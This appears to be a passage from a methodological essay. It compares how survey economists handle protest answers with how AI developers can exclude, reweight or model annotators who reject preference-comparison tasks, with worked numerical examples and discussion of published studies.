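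Excluding the protesters from this survey raised the average offer from $9.80 to $14.46. Removing 98 zeros from 305 answers raises any average by 47%, so the increase is not evidence of what protesters think of eagles. The researchers also fitted models to the yes-or-no answers. In one of these models, excluding protesters lowered the average from $20.43 to $15.77 but raised the median from $7 to $9. Protesters refuse at every price, which probably makes the fitted curve fall more slowly and gives more weight to a few very high values. Whether excluding them raises or lowers the estimate can therefore depend on the model.

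The Minnesota estimate changed more. Puri and colleagues counted protests and "not sure" answers as votes against the tax and conservatively estimated willingness to pay at $34.66 per household per year. When they dropped both groups, 131 of the 213 residents remained, 87% of whom had voted yes, and the estimate doubled to $70.34. Their other models produced no estimate because only 17 of the remaining residents had voted no. Protesters account for only part of the change, since more people were unsure than protested. Dropping the two groups would have raised the estimate however much their members valued the lakes, because they had all been counted as voting no. Puri and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the excluded people being less willing to pay.

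Halstead and colleagues recommend reporting a range, which for their average offer is $9.80 to $14.46. The lower end treats protests as true zeros, and the upper end assigns protesters the average offer of everyone else. Reporting both is more honest than reporting either figure alone, but the upper end is still too low if protesters value wildlife more than other people do.

### Estimating the missing answers

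Instead of dropping protesters or counting them as zeros, economists can try to estimate what they would have offered if they had accepted the question. Sample selection models do this with two equations, one for whether a person accepts the question and one for what the person would pay:

$$\text{accepts if } w\gamma + u > 0, \qquad \text{offer} = x\beta + \varepsilon$$

Here w and x are characteristics such as age and income, γ and β are the weights on them, and u and ε stand for everything the researchers did not measure. The effect of excluding protesters depends on ρ, the correlation between u and ε. If ρ is zero, protesters would have offered the same as other people with the same characteristics, and excluding them does not bias the estimate once the researchers adjust for those characteristics. If ρ is positive, people who are more willing to accept the question are also willing to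 pay more, so excluding protesters makes the estimate too high.

The two-step method, named after the economist James Heckman, works as follows:

1. Using all respondents, the researchers estimate how likely each person was to accept the question, given w.
2. For each person who accepted, they calculate λ = φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ), where φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ is the area under it up to that point. If someone had an 80% chance of accepting, λ is 0.35. At 50%, it is 0.80. A high value means that the person accepted against the odds, so u was probably high.
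3. They fit the offers of those who accepted, with λ as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, where σ is the standard deviation of ε.
4. They leave out the λ term and predict offers for everyone, including the protesters.

Suppose 80% of people accept the question, their average offer is €20, σ is €10 and ρ is 0.5, and everyone has the same measured characteristics. The correction is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.35, or €1.75, so the average for the whole population is €18.25. The protesters would have offered €11.25 on average.

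Nobody has seen the protesters' offers, so the method infers ρ from whether offers among those who accepted rise or fall with λ. If everyone has about the same chance of accepting, λ is nearly constant and there is no pattern to find. Halstead and colleagues' data would have posed this problem, because they could identify only 28% of the protesters from 17 characteristics, including age, income and hunting. Developers might do no better with annotators, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in their data.

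Another problem arises when the same characteristics predict both whether people accept the question and how much they offer, because λ may then closely follow a combination of variables already in the second equation. Strazzera, Genius and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay*, had this problem with data on forest recreation. They got better results by estimating both equations at once, which takes more computation. In their data, ignoring protests would have made the estimated value too high.

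Sometimes neither method can show whether there is any bias. Strazzera and Calia (1999), in *A Sample Selection Model for Protest Votes in Contingent Valuation Analyses*, found that very different values of the selection coefficient can fit the data almost equally well. If the data in the example above showed only that ρ lay between −0.5 and 0.5, the population average could be anywhere from €18.25 to €21.75. Strazzera and Calia still prefer the selection model in such cases because it reflects this uncertainty. Their preference is reasonable, since dropping protesters amounts to assuming that ρ is zero.

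### Dropping participants from experiments

Experimenters sometimes exclude participants who suspect deception or who fail a manipulation check, which tests whether they noticed or believed what the experimenter told them. If the experiment affects who becomes suspicious or fails the check, excluding those people can make an effect appear where none exists.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether annotators choose cautious responses more often when they believe their work protects children. The developer randomly assigns 200 annotators to two groups of 100, telling one group that their work protects children and the other that it will improve the assistant. Half of each group are trusting and choose the cautious response 70% of the time, while the other half are sceptics who choose it 30% of the time. Neither story changes anyone's choices, so both groups choose the cautious response 50%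 of the time.

Afterwards, the developer drops everyone who did not believe the story they were given. Of the 50 sceptics in each group, 40 disbelieved the story about children, but only 10 disbelieved the other story. The first group now has 50 trusting people and 10 sceptics, and the group as a whole chooses the cautious response 63% of the time. The second has 50 trusting people and 40 sceptics, and chooses it 52% of the time. The developer would conclude that the story about children raises caution by 11 points, but the whole difference comes from dropping more sceptics from the first group.

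The developer can avoid this by analysing everyone it assigned to each story. It could also measure scepticism before telling anyone a story and drop sceptics from both groups by the same rule, but the result would then apply only to trusting people.

Mørkbak and colleagues suggest that some of the differences in willingness to pay between survey question formats may reflect differences in how many people protest. A developer who tests two sets of instructions and drops the annotators who reject each set could similarly mistake a difference in rejection rates for a difference in preferences.

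### What carries over to comparisons of AI responses

The easiest lesson to transfer is to ask everyone for their reasons, including people who gave an ordinary answer. Most of Frey and Pirscher's protesters named a price for every improvement, and an annotator who objects to a comparison can just as easily pick a response. Developers can also report results with and without the annotators who object, using more than one definition of rejection.

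The protest rates in these surveys do not apply to annotators, because many protesters reject a tax or a donation and annotators pay nothing. In the New England survey, about 12% of respondents refused to put a dollar value on wildlife, and in the German survey, 8% of all reasons given were that money could not settle a moral question. These respondents are closer to an annotator who thinks nobody should compare two machine-written apologies, but the percentages are still weak evidence of how common such annotators are.

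Annotators also have no equivalent of a zero offer, because they don't name a price. A survey protester who offers nothing always lowers the average offer, but an annotator's click can move the score in either direction, so Halstead and colleagues' lower bound has no natural counterpart in annotation. A cautious range has to extend both ways, like the earlier one of 48% to 68% for the warm apology.

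Employment changes who answers. Only 19% of the Minnesota residents who received the questionnaire returned it, and many who disliked the idea may have thrown it away. Annotators who quit lose income, so more objectors may stay, but they also have more reason to hide their objections. The difference may matter most for suspicion. In the Japanese surveys, no more than 4% of protesters said they did not trust the survey, perhaps because distrustful people rarely complete one. A distrustful annotator, like the woman who thinks the lentil soup comparison is a test, has to keep answering to get paid.

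Developers have an advantage over most survey researchers because they can run repeated experiments on the same workforce. They could give a random half of the annotators an honest explanation of what the comparisons are for. If more people in that half accepted the task, comparing the two halves would show roughly how the extra people choose, provided the explanation did not change anyone's preference between the responses. This could work for the woman with the soup recipes, but not for the nurse, who already understands the task.

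Wrongly excluding people can also affect more results in a reward model than in a contingent valuation study, which usually estimates the value of one good, such as eagles in New England. If a developer excludes everyone who objects to machine-written apologies, the model's scores for condolence letters and wedding speeches may change too, even though nobody asked those annotators whether they objected to these as well.

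## Weighting annotators or modelling them separately

Excluding an annotator gives her judgments zero weight in training. A developer can instead reweight them, which keeps the judgments but changes how much they count. Fitting separate scores for different groups of annotators is another option, and it preserves disagreements that a single score would average out.

### How a weight can decide the result

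Take the father's apology again, where 48 of the 80 accepting annotators choose the warm draft (A) and all 20 rejecting annotators choose the plain one (B). If each of the 20 has weight w and everyone else has weight 1, A's share of the vote is

$$\frac{48}{80 + 20w}$$

The table's last column shows how often the trained assistant would write the warm draft under the same ideal conditions as before (two equally likely drafts and τ = 0.1).

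| Weight on the 20 | Share for A | Score gap | Assistant writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | −0.080 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 0.134 | 79% |
| 0 | 60% | 0.405 | 98% |

The majority changes at a weight of 0.8. Discounting these annotators by a quarter is therefore enough to make the warm draft win, though a developer might consider it a minor correction.

Developers usually estimate weights from the data instead of picking them by hand. The main methods treat a steady dissenter very differently.

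### Weights based on agreement

The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it for cases where the raters are AI models, but it works the same way for people. Each rater has a fixed table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for giving each answer when a particular answer is correct. Nobody knows the correct answers or the tables, so the method estimates both in turn:

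1. It takes the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the correct answer.
2. It counts how often each annotator gives each answer when the guess is A and when it is B.
3. It recalculates the probability of each correct answer, relying more on annotators who seem to make fewer errors.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

If an annotator is right with probability q whichever response is better, her vote for A changes the log-odds that A is better by ln(q/(1 − q)). The change is 2.197 if she is right 90% of the time, zero if she is right half the time, and −1.386 if she is right 20% of the time. In the last case, the method counts her vote for A as evidence for B.

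This works well for some of the people who chose the same note to the flatmate. The student in a hurry always clicks on the left response, whether or not it is better, so the method gives his votes no weight. The saboteur is wrong most of the time, so the method reverses his votes and recovers the information he was trying to hide.

Weighting votes by agreement with the majority works badly for the nurse. Suppose a fifth of her comparisons are about drug doses, and she disagrees with the majority on all of those but agrees with it on 90% of the rest, or 72% overall. Her votes have a weight of 0.944, compared with 2.197 for a colleague who agrees 90% of the time on everything. Her opinion of a soup recipe counts less than half as much as the colleague's, although they judge recipes equally well. If she judged only dose questions, alongside people who follow the definition of "harmless", the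 method would reverse her votes, as it would a saboteur's.

Dawid and Skene's method outperforms majority voting in simulations where items have correct answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of whom were adversarial. With five judgments per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the correct labels, a simpler reliability-weighted vote 88.1%, and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, the reliability-weighted vote did no better than majority voting, while Dawid and Skene's method kept a lead of 3.0 to 3.5 points. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), where up to 40% of simulated annotators were adversarial, majority voting deteriorated sharply and Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error.

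These simulations do not show how the method handles people who reject a task, because the simulated dissenters were designed to be wrong. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the method when agreement is modest (a kappa below 0.6) and there are at least three raters. The unpruned scores in HelpSteer2-Preference, with a kappa of 0.489, would qualify. But low agreement on preferences can mean that people want different things, in which case there may be no correct answer to recover.

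### A reliability parameter in the reward model

A developer can also estimate reliability while training the reward model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add one number per annotator, α, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{annotator } k \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

With α = 1, this is the usual model. With α = 0, the annotator chooses at random, and with a negative α, she tends to choose the response with the lower score. During training, α rises for annotators whose choices match the current scores, moves towards zero for those whose choices are unrelated to the scores, and becomes negative for those whose choices consistently contradict them.

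Suppose training gave the 20 who object to the apology an α of −1, because they had opposed the majority on many similar comparisons. Their votes for the plain draft would then count as votes for the warm one, A, which would have 68 of the 100 votes and a gap of 0.754, nearly twice the gap under exclusion. These annotators chose the plain draft because it deceives the daughter less, but their votes would make the assistant more likely to write the more persuasive warm draft.

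The formula also doesn't determine which side is right. Multiplying every score and every α by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the same data fit a model in which the majority are the adversaries. Hosseini and colleagues handle this by starting all the scores at zero and giving every annotator equal influence, so the majority sets the direction. In their synthetic experiments, the method found the correct direction in about 99% of cases where reliable annotators were the majority. It also beat three other methods on four simulated control tasks. They did not test it on language, and a majority that can reliably judge how a robot arm should move may not be reliable when the question is whether to withhold a drug dose.

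Letting reliability vary by topic would limit the damage. Hosseini and colleagues describe work by Czempin and colleagues in which an annotator's coefficient depends on the context and cannot be negative. The nurse would then keep her full influence on recipes, and the model would not reverse her votes on doses. But she would still lose influence on doses, the only topic where she objects.

### Counting contested comparisons for less

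Some methods weight the comparison instead of the annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), which trains the assistant directly on comparisons, estimates each annotator's reliability and makes smaller updates where reliable annotators disagree. Its stated aim is to down-weight "ambiguous or controversial comparisons". The calculation uses only annotators who picked a side, so a tie marked in protest has no effect on it.

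With the father's apology, a vote of 48 to 52 would produce a very small update, which would barely favor either draft. The assistant would still have to write something, and it would write whichever draft its earlier training and the less contested prompts had made more likely, so the objection would have little effect either way.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a milder version. They had an AI model judge each training pair ten times and set a margin of |k − 5|/5, where k is the number of judgments favouring the first response, so a unanimous verdict gives 1 and an even split gives 0. Training subtracts this margin from the score gap before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so the winner needs a larger lead the more the judgments agree. The correlation with estimated user preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on 106 prompts with several correct answers, and barely changed on prompts with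 one. Because the extra judgments came from an AI model, the margin can reflect an objection only if the model imitates people who object.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises the thinking behind many of these methods, arguing that high agreement scores require developers to eliminate divergent annotators or labels, and that developers then mistake the resulting consensus for quality. The claim that elimination is required goes too far, since agreement rose in the Multimodal RewardBench pilots as the instructions became clearer. But the criticism fits any method that measures an annotator's reliability by how often she agrees with the others.

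### Weights based on consistency

An alternative is to compare each annotator with herself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *How Humans Help LLMs* because preferences have no true label to check them against. In their model, an annotator either considers a comparison carefully and chooses according to the population's preferences, or chooses at random. The model does not cover the social worker, who reads both notes carefully and then picks the shorter one as a protest.

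Ghafouri and colleagues propose turning their four consistency tests into a reliability score, which multiplies the annotator's contribution to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_a \text{reliability}_a \times \text{loss}_a$$

The reliability score can be the average of the four test results or the lowest of them. This choice matters for an annotator who protests by always choosing the response on the left. She would pass when an item is repeated or reworded, but fail when the responses swap places, and probably also when the developer compares related items. Her average would be about one half and her lowest result about zero.

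A steady dissenter gains influence under these weights. Suppose the 20 who object to the apology choose the plain draft every time they see the pair, and so have a reliability of 1. The other 80 find the choice harder, repeat their answers 80% of the time, and have a reliability of 0.8. The warm draft's share is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 48}{0.8 \times 80 + 20} = 46\%$$

compared with 48% when everyone counts equally. Agreement-based weights would probably have reduced the influence of the same 20 people or reversed their votes. A developer who reports only that it "weighted annotators by reliability" has therefore left out the most important detail.

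The scores are also imprecise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20 repeats, a consistency score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it would be hard to distinguish that annotator from one at 65% or 95%. More repeats would help, and they are fairly cheap. In one of the researchers' examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

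### Weights that match a population

Survey researchers often weight respondents so that the sample resembles a population. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A developer could weight annotators the same way if it knew what share of users rejected machine-written apologies.

If 5% of users reject such apologies, compared with 20% of annotators, the 20 annotators who reject them each get a weight of 0.25 and the other 80 each get about 1.19. The warm draft then gets 57% of the weighted vote. If 40% of users reject them, the weights are 2 and 0.75, and the warm draft gets 36%. The plain draft wins whenever more than a sixth of users reject such apologies, the same threshold as before.

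These weights do not penalise dissent, but the developer has to find out how common dissent is among users. Weighting by age or education would be easier, but it corrects for rejection only to the extent that those traits predict it, and they predicted protest poorly in the New England wildlife survey. If few annotators object, the weighted result also depends heavily on those few. Suppose two annotators in 100 reject the task, but 20% of users do. Each of the two then has a weight of 10, and by a standard approximation, (Σw)²/Σw², the 100 annotators provide only as much information as 38 with equal weights.

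Developers can also choose weights that improve performance on a separate target dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) does this for reward models, weighting noisy training comparisons from many sources. The weights then depend on who judged the target dataset. If all of those annotators accepted the task, objections would probably lose weight, because they would not help predict the target judgments.

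### Separate models for groups and individuals

All the methods so far produce one score per response. A mixture model instead assumes that there are several groups, each with its own scores, and estimates which group each annotator probably belongs to. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a group that chooses the plainer apology 95% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time. An annotator who picks the plainer apology once has a 37% chance of belonging to the first group. If she picks it five times in a row, the chance is 95%.

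Even with many comparisons from each person, the model identifies only a group that prefers plain apologies. That group could include both people who object to machine-written apologies and people who like plain prose, and telling them apart requires knowing their reasons.

At the extreme, each annotator has her own model. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that people use a 0–100 rating scale differently, and reports that a single reward model can be accurate overall while being less accurate for individual annotators. Its remedy is partial pooling, a statistical method that combines each person's own data with the group's. In a simple version, the weight on the person's own average after n ratings is

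$$\frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau_0^2}$$

where σ is the typical spread of one person's ratings and τ₀ is the spread of true averages between people. Suppose these are 20 and 10 points, so the weight is n/(n + 4), and the nurse rates answers that state a dose 30 points higher than her colleagues do. After four ratings, the model puts her 15 points above the group. After 36, it puts her 27 points above. Partial pooling sensibly avoids reading too much into a few ratings, but it also means that the model underestimates an objection that an annotator rarely has occasion to express.

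In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer decides whose judgments count by choosing the makeup of a jury, such as how many seats go to women or to people of a certain age. The model then predicts how such a jury would vote, using its predictions for individual annotators. A jury of ten for the apology might give two seats to people who reject the task. On average, 48% of its votes would go to the warm draft, as in the full group of annotators. With one such seat the figure would be 54%, the same as if the developer had given the 20 objectors a weight of 0.44. Juries are easier to explain to outsiders than weights, since people can see who has a seat and argue about it.

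### Ten causes of disagreement

Knowing why annotators disagree helps in deciding whether separate scores are worthwhile. *Diverging Preferences* (ICML 2025) examined the datasets MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). Leaving aside cases where every annotator had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

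The researchers developed a list of ten causes by reading 100 of these pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
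| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the assistant is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table supports this, since errors in the responses contributed to at most a quarter of cases.

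No category covers rejection of the task. The researchers classified the pairs by reading them, so they would have put a protest under whatever differed between the responses. The nurse's choice would probably count as a disagreement about safety or about refusing, and the votes on the father's apology would look like aesthetic taste. The table therefore cannot show how many annotators rejected the task.

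### Reward models that predict disagreement

The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and measured how strongly the models favoured one response on 500 unseen pairs. Trained on majority labels from MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly more confident when annotators disagreed than when they agreed. It gave its preferred response an average probability of 78.6% where annotators agreed, 79.8% where they disagreed, and 82.0% where they strongly preferred opposite responses.

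Training on every annotator's label lowered the model's confidence across the board, to 66.9% on clear pairs and 66.3% on contested ones. Its confidence therefore barely distinguished the two, although keeping the minority's votes should in theory have helped.

Their alternative predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two responses then has a normal distribution:

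$$r_A - r_B \sim N\left(\mu_A - \mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\right)$$

Here ρ is a correlation that is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference of 1.5 or more as a strong preference for A, and a difference of −1.5 or less as a strong preference for B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each answer matches its actual share among the annotators.

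A single score would treat two pairs as identical if responses A and B have equal means in both, but the model's predictions also depend on the standard deviation of the difference. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call the pair a tie and that almost nobody will feel strongly. If it is 3, the model predicts 13% ties, with 31% strongly preferring A and another 31% strongly preferring B.

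A second alternative, which the researchers could train only on HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if scores of both 1 and 5 are likely.

In the table, accuracy is how often each model agreed with an annotator's choice, and detection is how often it ranked a contested pair as more contested than a clear one. Guessing would give a detection score of 0.5.

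| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-deviation model loses no accuracy, which is a good reason to use it. But even at the best detection score, the model ranks a contested pair below a clear one about 35% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing pairs for people to review, but it is too unreliable for deciding automatically which prompts are controversial.

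The researchers used the five-score model in roughly this way on WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI model judges responses to real users' requests. They read the 50 prompts that the five-score model ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the AI judge always preferred a response that complied. An annotator who thinks no assistant should answer a request would probably prefer a refusal, so a benchmark like this one would penalise an assistant that refused as she wanted.

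### Giving "neither" a score

If the form has a neither option, the developer can model it directly. Economists call such an answer an outside option. Fix its score at zero, so that the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is e⁰, because "neither" has a score of 0. If the 20 who object to the apology can now choose "neither" and all of them do, the votes are 48 for A, 32 for B and 20 for neither. The best-fitting scores are then r_A = ln(48/20) = 0.875 and r_B = ln(32/20) = 0.470.

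The gap between the drafts is 0.405, the same as under exclusion. In this model, the ratio of votes for A to votes for B does not depend on whether "neither" is available. The model therefore assumes that the 20 would have split 60 to 40 if the form had forced them to choose. Selection models like those for survey protesters can relax this assumption, with the same drawbacks.

The model does add information about how acceptable each response is. Suppose the two retirement jokes get six votes and four votes, and 90 annotators choose "neither". The gap between the scores is again 0.405, but the scores are −2.71 and −3.11. An ordinary reward model could not tell this pair from the apologies. With an outside option, a negative score means more annotators chose "neither" than chose that response. The developer could then train the assistant to offer something else when its best response scores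 below zero.

This only works if "neither" always means the same thing. If annotators also use it for wrong answers, as under NVIDIA's guidelines, a low score could mean either that the response is false or that people object to the request. The form should therefore offer separate options or ask for a reason.

A developer can test the assumption about the 20 by giving a random half of the annotators a form without the neither option. In that half, 60% will choose the warm draft if the model is right, but only 48% will if all the objectors choose the plain draft when forced. With 500 annotators on each form, the margin of error for the difference between the two forms is about 6.5 points, small enough to tell these cases apart.

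### Which score trains the assistant

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a developer with separate models still has to combine them or choose between them. Suppose one model covers the 80 who accept the apology task and gives the warm draft a lead of 0.405. Another covers the 20 who reject it and always choose the plain draft. No finite gap fits a group that never chooses A, so the developer has to cap it at some value c. Averaging the two models by group size gives the warm draft a lead of

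$$0.8 \times 0.405 - 0.2c$$

The plain draft wins if c is above 1.62, which corresponds to a group that chooses the plain draft 83% of the time. This technical setting, which few people outside the project would notice, therefore determines which apology the assistant writes.

Developers face a similar choice with a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could be cautious where reward estimates are uncertain, for example by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. If the warm draft has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the plain draft has 0.8 and 0.5, a developer who cares only about the average would choose the warm draft. A cautious developer who subtracts more than 0.2 standard deviations would choose the plain draft, which fewer people strongly dislike.

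Personalisation avoids the choice when people differ only in taste. An assistant could write warm thank-you notes for users who like warmth and plain ones for everyone else. It helps much less with the father's apology. People who think machines should not write apologies will rarely ask for one, so a model trained on their preferences would hardly ever affect an apology. They object to what the assistant does for the father and to what his daughter receives, and a model personalised to him leaves their objection out.

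## How the choice is justified

Whether a developer should keep the nurse's votes on drug doses depends on why it hired her. If it hired her to apply its definition of "harmless", those votes are wrong. If it hired her because nurses know about overdoses, they may be the best votes it has. Coyne separates three accounts of what annotators contribute and argues that developers rarely say which one they rely on.

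### Three accounts of the annotator's role

Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. On this account, which Coyne calls extension, annotators should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely.

Annotators may instead supply evidence, and their answers then give the designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence can be about a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.

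Finally, annotators may have authority, meaning that they help decide what the assistant does because of whom they represent, as legislators do, and need not show that their answer is correct. Coyne requires that the annotators be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by them to some degree, so a lone contractor has no such authority.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
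|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant expertise | People who represent the community or know its views | A random, representative group |
| What to ask | Which response best fits company policy? | Is this true, given what you know? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to validate | Agreement with the designers' labels or among annotators | Agreement among annotators | Neither kind of agreement | Neither kind of agreement |
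| How to combine votes | One winner is usually enough | One winner is usually enough | Keep the share of votes | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the default |

Some of these accounts conflict. A developer cannot choose annotators for agreeing with it and also claim that they have independent authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the designers' opinion and the truth are different targets. Coyne allows one exception, where the designers themselves want to track something outside themselves, such as real harm. Evidence and authority can go together, as with juries. People accept their verdicts partly because juries tend to be right and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

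### Applying the accounts to premise rejection

Coyne does not discuss annotators who reject the task, so the applications below are extrapolations from his accounts and not his own conclusions.

Under extension, annotators guess what the designers would prefer. The woman who thinks the lentil soup comparison is a test already does something close to this, since she tries to guess which recipe a supervisor prefers. The developer could simply tell her that nobody has marked a correct answer. The nurse is a bigger problem, and the developer may retrain or remove her. But if the designers wrote their definition to prevent harm, Coyne's exception applies, and her objection is a reason to check the definition first. The man who finds both retirement jokes unacceptable may be giving the answer the designers would give, in which case the form should have allowed it. If the designers would have picked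 a joke, they can drop his judgment of that pair. They can also drop the apology judgments of the annotator who thinks no assistant should write an apology, since they have already decided that theirs will. Neither objection is a reason to discard these two annotators' judgments of recipes.

If annotators supply evidence, the developer has to ask what each answer is evidence of. The woman with the soup recipes provides evidence of what she thinks a supervisor wants, which doesn't help the developer compare soups, so excluding her makes sense. The nurse's case is almost one of Coyne's examples, since he treats questions about medication doses as matters of factual evidence because designers know no more about them than annotators do. Removing her would discard expert evidence about harm. But if the developer only wants to know whether a response fits its definition, her click is misleading,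 because she knows which response fits and chooses the other.

A refusal can itself be evidence. Suppose annotators tick "both unacceptable" on 30% of the joke pairs that users would complain about and on 5% of the rest, and users would complain about one pair in ten. After a single refusal, the chance that a pair would draw complaints rises from 10% to 40%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.4$$

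A developer loses this information by deleting the refusal, and cannot collect it with a form that has only two buttons. The objection to machine-written apologies is useful too, but as evidence of how many people object to them, not of which draft is better, so the developer should count it separately.

The strongest reason against removing anyone is that it undermines the group's authority to decide for the public. Suppose a developer draws 100 adults at random and removes the 20 who reject the apology task. The remaining 80 represent only people who accept machine-written apologies, so their vote cannot decide for the public whether an assistant should write them. Replacing the 20 with people who accept the task would not restore the sample. The developer could instead let the 20 abstain, which would keep them in the group and record how many there were. The man with the jokes should be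 able to vote against both, since representatives have little power if they can only choose between options the developer wrote. The woman with the soup recipes needs an honest explanation and a second vote.

The nurse would also have a claim to help write the definition. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group chooses the principles and an AI model applies them, extending the group's judgment instead of the designers'. If annotators applied the principles instead, the developer could replace one who refused to follow them without weakening the group that chose the principles.

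The argument from authority seldom justifies keeping an annotator in existing datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic recruited contractors and crowdworkers rather than a random sample of the public, so their pools never had the authority that removing someone would supposedly undermine. The case for keeping the nurse must therefore rest on her knowledge.

Coyne recommends choosing the account question by question. He favours extension for tone, because there is no single correct tone and a company has some right to decide how its product talks. He favours authority for whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Who won has a factual answer, but refusing to give it raises issues of democratic legitimacy. He would collect separate annotations for each kind of question, which would allow a developer to overrule the nurse on tone and defer to her on doses. He acknowledges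 that somebody must still decide how much each set counts in the final reward.

### Three inconsistencies

Coyne describes three ways in which developers mix the accounts without noticing. In the first, which he calls self-defeat, one part of the procedure undermines another. For example, a developer that wants to learn community standards defeats its purpose by removing annotators who disagree with its staff.

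Coyne finds minor cases at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wanted contractors to extend its researchers' judgment, but it also treated them as sources of evidence when it asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups. Anthropic relied on its crowdworkers' own judgment, but it mixed in its staff's views by discussing hard cases with the crowdworkers in a Slack channel. Coyne thinks no coherent combination of accounts explains either choice. That seems too strict for OpenAI, since his own exception would cover researchers who wanted their assistant to avoid offending those groups.

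Fragmentation occurs when vague instructions like OpenAI's lead annotators to follow different accounts, so the reward model learns from a mixture of them. Coyne suggests this partly explains why annotators often agree so little. Fragmentation also weakens the case for exclusion, because a developer that never told annotators whose judgment to apply cannot fairly remove them for applying their own.

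Misattribution means describing the process as something it is not. For example, a developer might remove 20 annotators who objected to apologies written by its assistant, then announce that 100 members of the public had approved the assistant's way of writing them. Coyne warns that this can become "responsibility laundering", where the designers keep control but blame for harmful responses appears to shift to the annotators. Jury learning, which Coyne classes under authority, can be abused in the same way, because a jury chosen to leave out objectors does not meet his condition that the group be representative.

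### Prescribing one view or recording many

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had earlier drawn a simpler distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which set out one view for every annotator to apply, and descriptive guidelines, which ask annotators for their own views. Neither is better in general, but the researchers argue that a dataset is of little use for either purpose if its creators never chose between them.

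An experiment tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
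| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but works for any number of annotators. Agreement was 73.9%, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%, because most labels were the same.

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance fall back on their own views, which supports Coyne's complaint about vague instructions. A developer that gives annotators one sentence on harmlessness should expect them to interpret it differently than intended, and should not treat this as rejecting the task.

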